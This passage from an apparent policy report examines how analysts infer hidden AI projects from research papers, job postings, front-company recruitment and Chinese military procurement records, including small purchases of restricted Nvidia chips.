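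Zegart and Johnston collected the career data with automated scripts and describe no check against CVs. If the data mixed up namesakes, the errors could add foreign jobs to someone's record but not remove them. The figure of 111 would then be too low, and correcting it would strengthen the main conclusion. The same errors would inflate the citation counts and the number of people with US experience. They matter most for the study's account of long-stay researchers who took their expertise back to China, because that group has only nine members, including Minghua Zhang. Split records and unpublished work abroad have the opposite effect because they hide foreign experience, but they would have to be very common to overturn the finding that DeepSeek's staff trained mostly in China.

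Johnston and Zegart repeated the study in June 2026 with seven papers and 356 authors. They found that 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5%, had only Chinese ones, according to the Hoover Institution. The share changed by less than two percentage points between the studies, which means little because coverage fell from 90% of authors to 76%. If all 85 missing authors had worked abroad, the China-only share would be 41%, and if none had, it would be 65%.

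The median author's citations rose from 249 to 681 in the same period, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers so often. Every co-author gets credit for all of a paper's citations. DeepSeek lists data annotators and business staff as authors alongside engineers, so a heavily cited paper makes all of them look like more accomplished scientists.

### Less detail after GPT-4

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the composition of its training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld all of these, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Other companies also became more guarded. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Google had told its AI researchers to share papers only after their work had become products. In April 2025 the Financial Times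 reported, based on accounts from current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

A publication tracker can miss this change completely. The GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 report each count as one AI publication, but only the GPT-3 paper is useful for estimating training compute. The GPT-4 report still named its contributors and their roles, so for a while talent mapping suffered less than technical analysis.

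The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, measures disclosure more directly. Its compilers score developers on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, how it works and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives scores from 12 to 54 for the ten companies in the first edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average reached 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40.

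Part of that fall comes from stricter scoring. The compilers revised the indicators for 2025 and raised the requirements for several of them, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Changes in the list of companies can't explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, reported in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, but the new criteria may explain some of it. Comparing subjects within the 2025 edition is more reliable than comparing scores across years, and training data and training compute were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

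### Whether silence reveals a secret project

Flerov treated missing physics papers as a sign of a bomb program. An AI laboratory that stops publishing may also have a secret project, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often laboratories without one stop publishing too.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a laboratory has a secret project, and a 90% chance that such a project would make it stop publishing relevant papers. If only 1% of laboratories without a secret project would stop publishing, then a halt in publication raises the analyst's estimate from 5% to about 83%. If 60% would stop anyway to protect their products, the estimate rises to only about 7%. These numbers are invented, but academic physics before the war was much closer to the 1% case, and commercial AI since 2023 is closer to the 60% case.

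The commercial explanation also better fits what the laboratories withheld and when. They became more secretive as their models started to earn money, and they withheld details that would help a competitor build the same thing. OpenAI publicly sold access to GPT-4 but refused to describe how the model worked. A six-month embargo makes sense if a company wants a head start, but very little sense if it wants to conceal a program altogether. Copyright lawsuits give developers another ordinary reason to say little about their training data.

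Competition doesn't explain everything. Stanford HAI attributes the differences in transparency mainly to individual companies' choices rather than to industry-wide incentives. OpenAI also cited safety, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it mattered. Nor does the commercial explanation rule out a secret project, because a company that already says nothing about its training methods could begin one without any visible change in its publications. Missing such a project is a worse problem for analysts than a false alarm.

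A lack of papers may still be informative where researchers have strong reasons to publish, such as at a university or a state institute that promotes people for their papers. If a dozen authors there stop publishing on one subject at about the same time, while colleagues in neighbouring fields continue and their institution sells nothing related to the subject, commercial secrecy is unlikely to be the reason. An analyst would have to look for this pattern in the papers themselves, because ETO's national totals are too coarse and its data for the latest two years are too incomplete. Even then, the authors may have moved to a company that doesn't let them publish.

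## Job postings and recruitment data

A laboratory that stops publishing still has to hire, and it usually has to say something about the work to attract the right people. Analysts use job postings, which show whom an employer is looking for, and employment histories, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, which show who says they already work there.

### How data companies clean the records

Lightcast, a labour-market data company, collects postings with spiders, programs that regularly visit a website and copy its new advertisements. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* reports more than 220,000 sources, including job boards and company websites. The same vacancy often appears on several sites, so each spider skips advertisements it has already copied from its own site, and software then compares job titles, companies and locations across sites. Removing duplicates eliminates up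 to 80% of the jobs Lightcast collects. Lightcast then extracts details such as skills and salary from the remaining postings and converts different versions of a company's name into one.

Software that matches duplicate job postings can undercount or overcount openings. It may count two separate openings as one if they have the same title and are in the same city. If a recruitment agency's advertisement names only the agency, the software may fail to match it to the employer's own version and count the job twice.

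Analysts commonly make a list of AI skills and count the job postings that ask for them. Stanford's AI Index and the OECD both use versions of this "basket-of-skills" approach (O'Kane, 2024). The result depends on the list and on the software that tags the skills. Lightcast revises its tags every four weeks, so the count for a past month can change between two downloads. Outsiders also have trouble checking the counts. In *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) complain that posting data are hard to access and lack a standard or transparent method. They published their own extraction tools, which they had run on more than 155 million advertisements.

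Revelio Labs mainly works with profiles. Its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) covers how it removes duplicate profiles, standardizes job titles, and corrects for people who are slow to report a new job. It also covers sampling weights, which compensate for occupations in which few people have profiles. If half of a country's programmers and a tenth of its electricians had profiles, each programmer's profile would count as two people and each electrician's as ten. Revelio compares its US totals with official employment surveys, which is a useful check on national figures, but no such survey exists for the staff of one AI project.

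The workforce figures in ETO's *Private-Sector AI Indicators* come from Revelio's profiles, not job advertisements, although the documentation sometimes calls them job-posting metrics. Revelio sorts jobs into 1,000 roles. CSET's researchers picked out 111 highly technical roles and another 26 that they counted only for people with a technical degree. Their narrower category of "AI workers" covers people in data science and technical research, who must have a relevant degree if their job requires one.

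ETO advises extreme caution with these figures for companies outside the United States. China and Russia block LinkedIn, and a local Chinese version operated only from 2021 to 2023. The figures also date from late 2024, so a Chinese laboratory's job postings are a better guide to what it is doing now.

### What a posting can reveal

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, June 2026) examined vacancies at six Chinese companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, wanted an engineer to speed up its language models using CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and a library that works only with Nvidia's chips. This is strong evidence that ByteDance runs models on Nvidia hardware, though not that it broke any export rule. Another ByteDance posting gave priority to people who knew Ascend and Cambricon chips, the Chinese alternatives. Neither posting shows how many chips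 of each kind the company has. Wu and colleagues found nothing about Chinese companies renting computing power abroad.

An unusual location can be informative. Of the postings that gave a location, 93% listed Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, so a vacancy in a remote city with cheap electricity stands out. A security clearance requirement suggests government work but rarely shows what kind.

The skills listed in job postings can also reveal an unannounced product. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found 15 openings at OpenAI for a consumer device. One mentioned imaging systems for a portable, battery-powered product, another involved running models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. These three postings together suggest a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip, a more specific conclusion than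 any one of them would support.

Team size is much harder to infer. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing might produce one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. Experience requirements are also easy to misread. Wu and colleagues found that US laboratories asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and Chinese ones for 1.6, but the Chinese figure rises to 3.4 if they count only postings that state a number. These figures are minimums, so the people hired may have much more experience.

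The date of a posting shows when a company was recruiting, but employers usually take postings down once they fill the job, so someone has to save them first. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings from OpenAI and Anthropic, which lets analysts see when a new kind of role first appeared.

### Facebook, DeepSeek and Anthropic

In April 2018, Bloomberg's *Facebook May Be Getting Into the Chip Business* (2018) reported that Facebook was forming a team to design its own chips, citing job listings and people familiar with the matter. One listing was for a manager to build an organization working on custom chips and the software that runs them. Bloomberg inferred that the work was at an early stage, which was reasonable given that Facebook was still looking for someone to build the team. Five weeks later, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, confirmed that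 the company was designing chips, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Is Designing Chips to Help Filter Live Videos* (2018).

The inference was correct, but Facebook had made little effort to hide the project. Firstpost's *Facebook could be forming a team to develop its own chipsets* (2018) notes that LeCun had shared the vacancies on Twitter himself. The case shows that postings can reveal a project before a company announces it, but it is little evidence that they would do so when the company is trying to keep the project secret.

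In April 2026 DeepSeek advertised several senior jobs in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with plenty of power and a climate that suits data centres. CnTechPost took this as a sign that DeepSeek planned to build its own data centre there (*DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch*, 2026). Kevin Xu, a technology analyst, had assumed that DeepSeek's data centres were mainly in Hangzhou or Beijing, but he changed his mind because the advertisement supported a Bloomberg report of the company's presence in the region (*Why is DeepSeek Hiring in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia?*, 2026).

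Later evidence supports this. In August, DeepSeek's website advertised for electrical, ventilation and civil engineers to work on large-scale data centre construction, with jobs in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* cites a further Bloomberg report that the Ulanqab site would have a capacity of one gigawatt and partly open by the end of 2027. The location is therefore well supported, but the size comes only from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Energy Mag notes that DeepSeek has not publicly announced the project.

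Anthropic's chip project shows why a lack of job postings should be interpreted cautiously. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 chip-related openings at OpenAI and none at Anthropic, and described Anthropic as having no internal effort to develop chips. About two weeks later, Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was exploring the idea but had no dedicated team. Liu's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* later reported early-stage design work.

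Anthropic confirmed the project in August, when a listing for its "custom silicon team" appeared, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. The listing asked for someone who could make important decisions "without a large organization behind them", which suggests a small team. The lack of chip job postings in March was consistent with having no dedicated team, but it was poor evidence about the company's plans, which journalists with inside sources learned of months before the listing.

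### Advertised jobs and real ones

Lightcast describes postings as a measure of "recruitment marketing" and warns that they are not the same as vacancies. Employers sometimes advertise jobs that don't exist, to collect CVs for later or to look as if they are growing. They may also repost an old vacancy to move it up the search results, which can look like a burst of hiring. Agencies post duplicates, and some advertise speculatively for clients they hope to win.

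Employers also use the term AI loosely. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched several hundred thousand postings for nearly 600 AI keywords and classified each posting by the words around those keywords. The classification helps separate employers who want someone to build AI from those who mention it without a clear purpose.

These errors mostly make hiring look larger than it is. For hidden projects, the bigger problem is unadvertised hiring. A manager can recruit former colleagues through referrals or move staff from another team. Government contractors can fill a classified post with someone who already has a clearance, without advertising it. A parent company or supplier can also do the work. DeepMind's postings reveal little about its sales because Google's sales staff handle them. In March 2026 xAI advertised 27 jobs labelling and preparing training data,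 while its rivals tended to outsource this work or recruit for it less visibly. An analyst who compared only the advertisements might wrongly conclude that the rivals used no human labellers.

### Recruitment through front companies

An employer can also advertise openly under another identity. In March 2025, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had set up a subsidiary in Taiwan that posed as a Samoan company to recruit engineers (Reuters, *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*). The bureau had searched 34 locations that month while investigating 11 Chinese companies. SMIC did not respond to requests for comment (Taipei Times, 2025). That summer, investigators searched 70 more locations in a probe of 16 companies (Reuters, *Taiwan Probes Chinese Firms for Poaching Chip Talent*, 2025).

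The raids continued in March 2026, covering 11 companies suspected of unlawfully recruiting people in chip design, AI and related fields, according to Taipei Times (2026). The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent* describes another round in July and August, and says that companies also use staffing agencies to hide who is hiring. None of the companies in that round has been convicted.

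*166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) retells one engineer's experience from an investigation by the news site Rest of World. In 2020 a chip designer in Hsinchu, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, joined Blue Ocean Smart System, which he believed was an American company, to work on an AI chip. The company paid him $120,000 a year, about twice the industry average. He gradually noticed that he had never spoken to an American colleague and that he was sending his designs to people in Nanjing. Investigators raided the office in 2021 and alleged that the company was a front for a Nanjing firm whose Chinese name differed from its own by one character.

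A posting from such a company could correctly describe the job, skills and location and still mislead an analyst about which country is behind the project. Employment histories would mislead in the same way, because staff who believe they work for an American company will say so on their profiles. An analyst could search company registers for similar names, but the search would also return many unrelated companies. OpenAlex made this kind of false match when it linked two organizations through the words "System Equipment".

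Court records provide some ground truth. The Investigation Bureau told Rest of World that over six years it had completed investigations of 166 technology cases involving allegedly hidden ties to China. Rest of World found court records for 36 of these, all of which ended in convictions for operating without approval. Thirty-three involved companies doing research or chip design. There may be more convictions, as cases become public only after a judgment. The convictions don't prove that anyone stole technology. Prosecutors in Hsinchu bring charges in about 70% of their illegal-operation cases but only about 20% of their trade-secret cases, because a missing permit is easier to prove.

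Chinese officials call the raids politically motivated. Hui He, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Rest of World that Chinese companies opened offices in Taiwan and elsewhere for ordinary commercial reasons. That may be true of many of them, but a company with ordinary commercial reasons can still hide its ownership. Taiwan requires Chinese companies to get approval before they operate there, so a company that expects a refusal has a strong reason to use a front. One networking equipment maker, Gongjin Electronics, allegedly used one after Taiwan rejected its application. Chinese companies have less reason to hide their ownership where there is no such rule. MiniMax, one of the six companies that Wu and colleagues studied, had 16 openings in San Francisco under its own name.

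### Screening 5,000 employers

Facebook, DeepSeek and Anthropic were already under close watch. Finding an unknown project means searching a much larger group of employers, nearly all of which have no such project. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 employers run an undisclosed AI project, and that an analyst screens all 5,000 employers' postings for a suspicious combination of skills. If the screen flags 60% of the employers with a project and 2% of the others, it will flag 6 employers with a project and about 100 without one. Only about one in 18 flagged employers would have a project, and the screen would miss four projects.

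A second sign can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose the analyst checks whether each of the 106 employers has recently applied for a very large electricity connection. Half of the employers with a project have applied, as have 5% of those without one. That leaves three real projects and five false alarms.

Independence here means that innocent employers flagged by the screen are no more likely than other innocent employers to show the second sign. But the same harmless activity often produces both signs. A bank building an ordinary data centre might advertise for the skills that trigger the screen and also apply for an electricity connection. If 40% of the falsely flagged employers had applied for a connection, the second check would leave 40 false alarms instead of five.

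| Stage | Real projects left | False alarms left | Chance that a remaining employer has a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 | 4,990 | 0.2% |
| After screening the postings | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| After an independent second sign | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| After a second sign that shares a cause with the first | 3 | 40 | 7% |

Even the independent sign has a drawback, since the analyst now misses seven of the ten projects. A three-in-eight chance of being right justifies a closer look but is far too low to support an accusation.

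A positive result from the same screen is much more convincing when analysts already suspect the company. If they put the chance of a project at 30% before looking at the postings, a positive result raises it to about 93%. This is one reason the method looks better in well-known cases than it would in a search for unknown ones.

### When AI does more of the research

All these methods assume that a larger project needs more people. That assumption weakens if researchers hand much of their work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, had recently been doubling roughly every month. The estimate measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much useful research results, and a company could use agents to do more research rather than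 to hire fewer people.

AI agents make hiring a worse guide to a project's size. Suppose two laboratories each advertise 20 research jobs, but only the second uses agents, and each of its researchers supervises enough of them to do the work of four more people. The second project is five times the size of the first, with the same number of postings. To correct for this, an analyst would have to know how much work agents do at each laboratory, and that figure could be out of date within months. A hidden project that used agents would also have to recruit fewer people from the small worldwide pool of frontier researchers, so it would have less need to advertise.

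In March 2026, research jobs made up only 7% of OpenAI's openings and 12% of Anthropic's, while sales and related jobs made up 28% and 31%. This probably reflects the companies' rapid commercial growth more than automation, but it means that total hiring was already a poor measure of research.

Agents also need computing power, and people still have to build and maintain the data centres that supply it. DeepSeek's advertisements for electrical and ventilation engineers may therefore remain useful for longer than its advertisements for researchers.

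## Public procurement records

Public bodies that buy computing equipment or AI software often have to advertise the purchase and announce who won the contract. These notices are most useful for studying organizations that publish little else about their work. Researchers have relied on them heavily in work on China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

### What each stage of a purchase proves

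A purchase usually runs from a request for proposal through bids and an award notice to delivery. Some buyers then publish a completion notice.

| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposal | The buyer wanted these goods on these terms | Whether anyone could supply them |
| Bid | A company offered to supply them | Whether it had them or could get them |
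| Award notice | The buyer chose a supplier, often at a stated price | Whether the goods arrived |
| Completion notice | The buyer accepted the goods | Where they came from and what they are for |

A procurement request is good evidence of what a buyer wants because suppliers need an accurate description to set a price. An award is better evidence that a supplier can obtain the goods. Chinese purchasing agencies must verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce it as the winner, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (November 2026). An award for a restricted chip therefore suggests that the seller could obtain one, although the check may involve only paperwork.

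Payment terms can also help show whether a purchase was completed. Reuters' *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*, from January 2024, found that many tenders required suppliers to deliver and install the equipment before being paid, and that most universities published notices of completion. In December 2023, for example, Chongqing University requested one brand-new A100, an older Nvidia chip about a third as fast as the H100. A notice the following month recorded the delivery. Although this purchase is unusually well documented, it is still unclear how the seller got the chip.

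### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

Georgetown's CSET has published three studies based on PLA procurement records. In the first, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 AI-related contracts that PLA units and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. They found these among about 66,000 procurement records, sorted them by hand into seven kinds of application, and used an AI research assistant to check the sorting. Some of the contracts were for systems to identify undersea vehicles or track US Navy ships.

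"Harnessed Lightning", a 2021 CSET report, identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese military, only 8% of which were under US export controls or sanctions. Some specialized in buying foreign data or components and reselling them to sanctioned Chinese defence companies or PLA units. Journalists later found similar intermediaries selling Nvidia chips.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* covered only eight months of public notices, so it can't show how much the PLA buys in secret. CSET published the underlying records in *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, so other researchers can check how the team classified each contract.

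The second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), is much larger, with 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military work. The study averaged 119 notices a month, compared with about 43 in the first, but this increase is a poor measure of growth in military AI because the two teams selected their notices differently.

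McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract, and examined the 338 that had won two or more in greater detail. (Their appendix gives 1,747 winners, possibly because it counts subsidiaries separately from their parent companies.) Of the 338, 243 were what they call nontraditional vendors, companies that do not report being state-owned. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But the state-owned companies' contracts had a higher total stated value, $242.9 million compared with $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors. The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned defence conglomerate, won 90 contracts, while no nontraditional vendor won more than 20.

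The classification depends on what companies disclose about themselves, so a company that hides its state ownership counts as nontraditional. The category also includes companies with obvious official connections. Sichuan Tengden, which makes military drones, was founded by a former engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute and received large investments from two regional governments. iFlytek Digital, the nontraditional vendor with the most contracts, used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, an AI company on the Entity List. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021 to a group ultimately owned by iFlytek executives. The study is good evidence that the PLA buys from many small and recently founded companies, but weaker evidence that those companies are independent of the state.

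McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, about the same as research institutions (61%) and state-owned companies (63%). They treat this as a sign of real competition but acknowledge that the notices name at most the three strongest bidders. If small companies often finish fourth or fifth and state-owned ones rarely do, the true success rate of small companies is lower than the recorded rate.

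The records are more useful for checking other open sources, such as the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's ratings of Chinese universities by the risk that their work supports the military. Of the 51 universities with at least two AI contracts, the institute rated 14 as medium or low risk and did not include eight in its tracker. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

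### Totals and trends

Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 included a value. These values total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. If the other notices had the same average, the total would be about $732 million. But their values may be missing because the contracts are sensitive, in which case their average could be quite different. China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year, and the sample excludes classified purchases, so neither total is an estimate of what the PLA spends on AI.

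Missing records can distort even the trend. McFaul and colleagues lacked a set of records from January to April 2023, which would have exaggerated the growth from 2023 to 2024, so they compared only May to December of each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, which is a 20% increase, although they report it as 16%. The total value rose by 12.5%.

### Sorting notices with a language model

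To find notices about AI, the team first searched a larger collection of military procurement documents for a long list of Chinese AI terms. They then classified each result in two ways. They checked the project's title against two more lists of words, one indicating AI and the other indicating something else. They also gave the document to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a definition of an AI-related purchase. The team accepted the answer if both methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the document and decided.

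Reviewing only the notices on which the two methods disagree concentrates human effort on the difficult cases, but nobody reviews a notice that both methods get wrong. Suppose each method misclassifies 10% of 10,000 notices. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about 100 notices. If each method also gets wrong half of the notices the other misclassifies, the number rises to 500. Some correlation is likely because both methods use the same title. The list of AI words includes "server", "data" and "software", which appear in the titles of many ordinary IT contracts.

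The same model extracted the winner, price and bidders from each notice. The team checked a subset of the results by hand and describes the method as accurate, but the appendix doesn't give the size of the subset or an error rate. By comparison, precision and recall figures have been published for CSET's classifier for research papers.

The definition matters at least as much as the model's accuracy. It covers any purchase that "may involve" developing or deploying AI, hardware that may support it, and the collection or processing of data, but excludes medical systems. The $535.5 million is therefore better described as spending that could involve AI, and some of the equipment may never run an AI model.

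### What the PLA asks for

The third study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests, rather than awards, from the same two years. The researchers found them with the same combination of keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, and also used the model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on intelligence, communications and command, and checked the translations against the Chinese text.

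Requests describe products in more detail than award notices do. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of faked video, audio and text in at least ten languages, with tools for replacing people's faces. There was also strong interest in tracking ships and detecting submarines, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as an effort to counter US naval advantages.

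The researchers suggest that the PLA publishes such details to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. If they are right, the requests are a biased sample of the PLA's priorities, over-representing software that civilian companies can provide and leaving out weapons that the PLA buys from its usual suppliers. They found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which is consistent with their view that the PLA was buying prototypes.

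The wording of procurement requests is sometimes ambiguous. The Chinese term for "target" can also mean an object that a sensor is trying to detect, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics. When in doubt, the researchers included the request. They didn't count requests by technique or military task because many documents were too vague or fitted several categories. The study is therefore better at showing that the PLA wants a capability than at ranking its priorities.

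The requests don't show whether the PLA got what it asked for. A single purchase may produce several documents before the award, and some awards may be secret, so the difference between 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards doesn't mean that two-thirds of the requests failed. Probasco and colleagues omit references to individual requests, which are no longer online, so other researchers have less to check than they did for the 2021 study.

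### The search for restricted Nvidia chips

Some requests in the CSET collection were for advanced chips from Nvidia and its US competitor AMD. Journalists had already begun searching Chinese tenders for these chips by name, which is easier than deciding which purchases count as AI, because an A100 is on the US control list whatever the buyer uses it for.

In January 2024 Reuters reported more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state entities had obtained Nvidia A100 chips. The US had restricted exports of the A100 and H100 to China since September 2022. Tsinghua University had bought about 80 A100s since then, but most purchases were much smaller. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which was under US export restrictions, bought six to train an AI model. A PLA body in Wuxi sought three A100s and later an H100, but Reuters couldn't identify the suppliers because the military tenders were heavily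 redacted. None of the sellers Reuters did identify was Nvidia or an approved retailer.

That April, Reuters' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* covered purchases made after the US had tightened its rules again. It counted only tenders with an announced winner, and found that 10 Chinese organizations had obtained restricted chips in Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte servers from 11 little-known sellers. Reuters could not rule out that the sellers were using stock from before the new restrictions.

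By 2026, at least seven Chinese universities with military links were seeking Nvidia's H200 chips, mostly in small numbers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*. The new US licences for selling the H200 to China normally exclude blacklisted universities and military users. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether any had succeeded, and found no evidence that anyone had broken export rules. It also identified more than 25 military-linked universities and laboratories using or seeking older Nvidia chips, but its records went back to 2011, long before the restrictions began.

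In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's public list of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with a commercial database of procurement awards. At least 23 partners had won contracts since 2022 with organizations on the Entity List or linked to the military, worth about 1.7 million yuan on average. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips or equivalents, but the records didn't show that every contract included Nvidia products, or that the winners delivered anything. The partner list was current only at the time of publication, so some companies may have won their contracts before they became partners.

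Most of the 2024 cases are purchases with a winning bidder, while Bloomberg's H200 cases are attempts to buy or rent the chips, and The Wire China's are links between Nvidia's partners and restricted buyers.

### Bought or rented

Reuters reported on the subject again in November 2026, citing 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. Some were for chips, and others were for access to servers the buyer did not own. The most important buyer was Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001.

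| Buyer and date in 2026 | Bought or rented | Chips | Contract value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school, October | Bought | 2 H200s | 874,700 yuan |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school, January | Rented for seven months | 16 H200s, under two contracts | 882,700 yuan |
| Shenzhen University, September | Bought | 3 H100s | 769,800 yuan |
| Beihang University, April | Bought | 4 A800s | 489,000 yuan |
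| Wuhan University of Technology, June | Bought | 1 H100 in a server | 355,000 yuan |

The purchases Reuters itemizes, including some not in the table, total 20 chips. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* reports that Northwestern Polytechnical bought two more H200s in September for 796,000 yuan. AFP found that both of the university's purchase notices had since gone offline.

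The prices offer a rough check on whether the rentals are genuine. Eight H200s running continuously for seven months would provide about 41,000 chip-hours, so the university paid just under 11 yuan per chip-hour. A separate notice for the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences lists access to H800s, a restricted chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, at 10 yuan per chip-hour. The similar prices suggest that both universities paid normal market rates.

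Buying was much more expensive. Each H200 bought in October cost about as much as renting one for four and a half years at the January rate. This may be because the rented servers were abroad, where the chips are cheaper, but the records contain little information about where the servers were or where the chips came from. Location also matters legally, because until the US changed its rules in November 2026, a Chinese university could often rent chips in a foreign data centre without anyone exporting them to China.

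### Whether a few dozen chips matter

Nvidia's replies have changed with the evidence. In April 2024 it told Reuters that the products in the tenders were widely available before the restrictions and were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide". In 2026 it told Bloomberg that it would be "silly" to think that China's military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes) when it had more than enough domestic chips. It also told The Wire China that companies are free to join its partner network and that joining does not mean they receive its products.

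Nvidia's critics say the records show a working supply route. Ryan Fedasiuk, who led the 2021 CSET study, told Bloomberg that Chinese military buyers ask for Nvidia chips because nobody can match their quality and there aren't enough Huawei-designed alternatives. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said one server with eight chips is enough to adapt a leading Chinese AI model for work on autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

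Nvidia is right about the numbers in the public records. Its argument about old stock was also reasonable in 2024, since many of the tenders were for A100s that could have reached China before September 2022. But old stock can't explain the H200s, which went on sale after the US had restricted exports of such powerful chips to China. And if Chongqing University received the new chip it asked for, not all the chips were second-hand.

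The critics have good evidence that Chinese universities can repeatedly obtain small batches of restricted chips. The purchases continued for four years, involved many sellers, and in 2024 often ended with a completion notice. The records don't show that the same route could supply thousands of chips, or that a particular seller broke US law. Buying the chips is legal in China, and any violation would depend on how the chips entered the country.

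It is harder to say how much the PLA needs Nvidia chips. A university may prefer them simply because its researchers already know the software. The press coverage is also less independent than the number of articles suggests. Fedasiuk comments in both Bloomberg and The Wire China, and Sam Bresnick, who worked on the two later CSET studies, also comments in The Wire China.

### Small purchases and large training runs

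In its January 2024 article, Reuters cited an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that training a model like OpenAI's GPT would take more than 30,000 A100s. Tsinghua's 80 are less than 0.3% of that. Each of the 16 H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical rented is faster than an A100, but 30,000 A100s could do seven months of the H200s' work in about nine hours if both groups ran at the same fraction of their peak speed.

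Adding up purchases by different universities doesn't produce a large cluster either. Chips training one large model have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, which is impractical across dozens of campuses. But a small group of chips can still do useful work. Northwestern Polytechnical rented H200s for fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with further training) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its results. Another university contract, for at least 24 rented A100s, was for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations. Simulations of this kind aren't AI, but engineers use them to design aircraft and missiles.

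Larger purchases could still be missing from these records. Reuters said the databases it searched in 2024 covered only a fraction of purchases by Chinese state entities. Private companies, which run most of China's large AI projects, generally don't have to publish tenders. Tenders therefore show only the minimum that public bodies have bought. Estimating the total number of smuggled chips requires other evidence, such as customs data.

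### Procurement data outside China

The largest international collection, the World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026), used GPT-5 to classify whole databases from the World Bank, the Open Contracting Partnership and Tenders Electronic Daily, the EU's official site for public contracts. Of the 6,127,564 contracts classified, the collection contains the 17,865 (about 0.3%) that the model identified as AI-related and that could be matched to a country income group.

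If GPT-5 wrongly flagged only one non-AI contract in 1,000, the dataset could contain about 6,100 false matches, a third of the total. The World Bank's summary of the dataset does not include an error rate. Coverage also varies. EU law generally requires only contracts above certain values to appear on the EU site, so a purchase of two chips, like Northwestern Polytechnical's, might not be listed.

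CSET, working with the data company Govini, found 806 US federal contracts that explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning. They were worth about $536 million from 2005 to early 2023, with over half of the spending in 2022. This total is not comparable to the nearly identical $535.5 million in the PLA notices. The US figure covers about 18 years and all federal agencies but leaves out contracts that don't mention either term, while the Chinese figure covers two years and one military, with a much looser definition.

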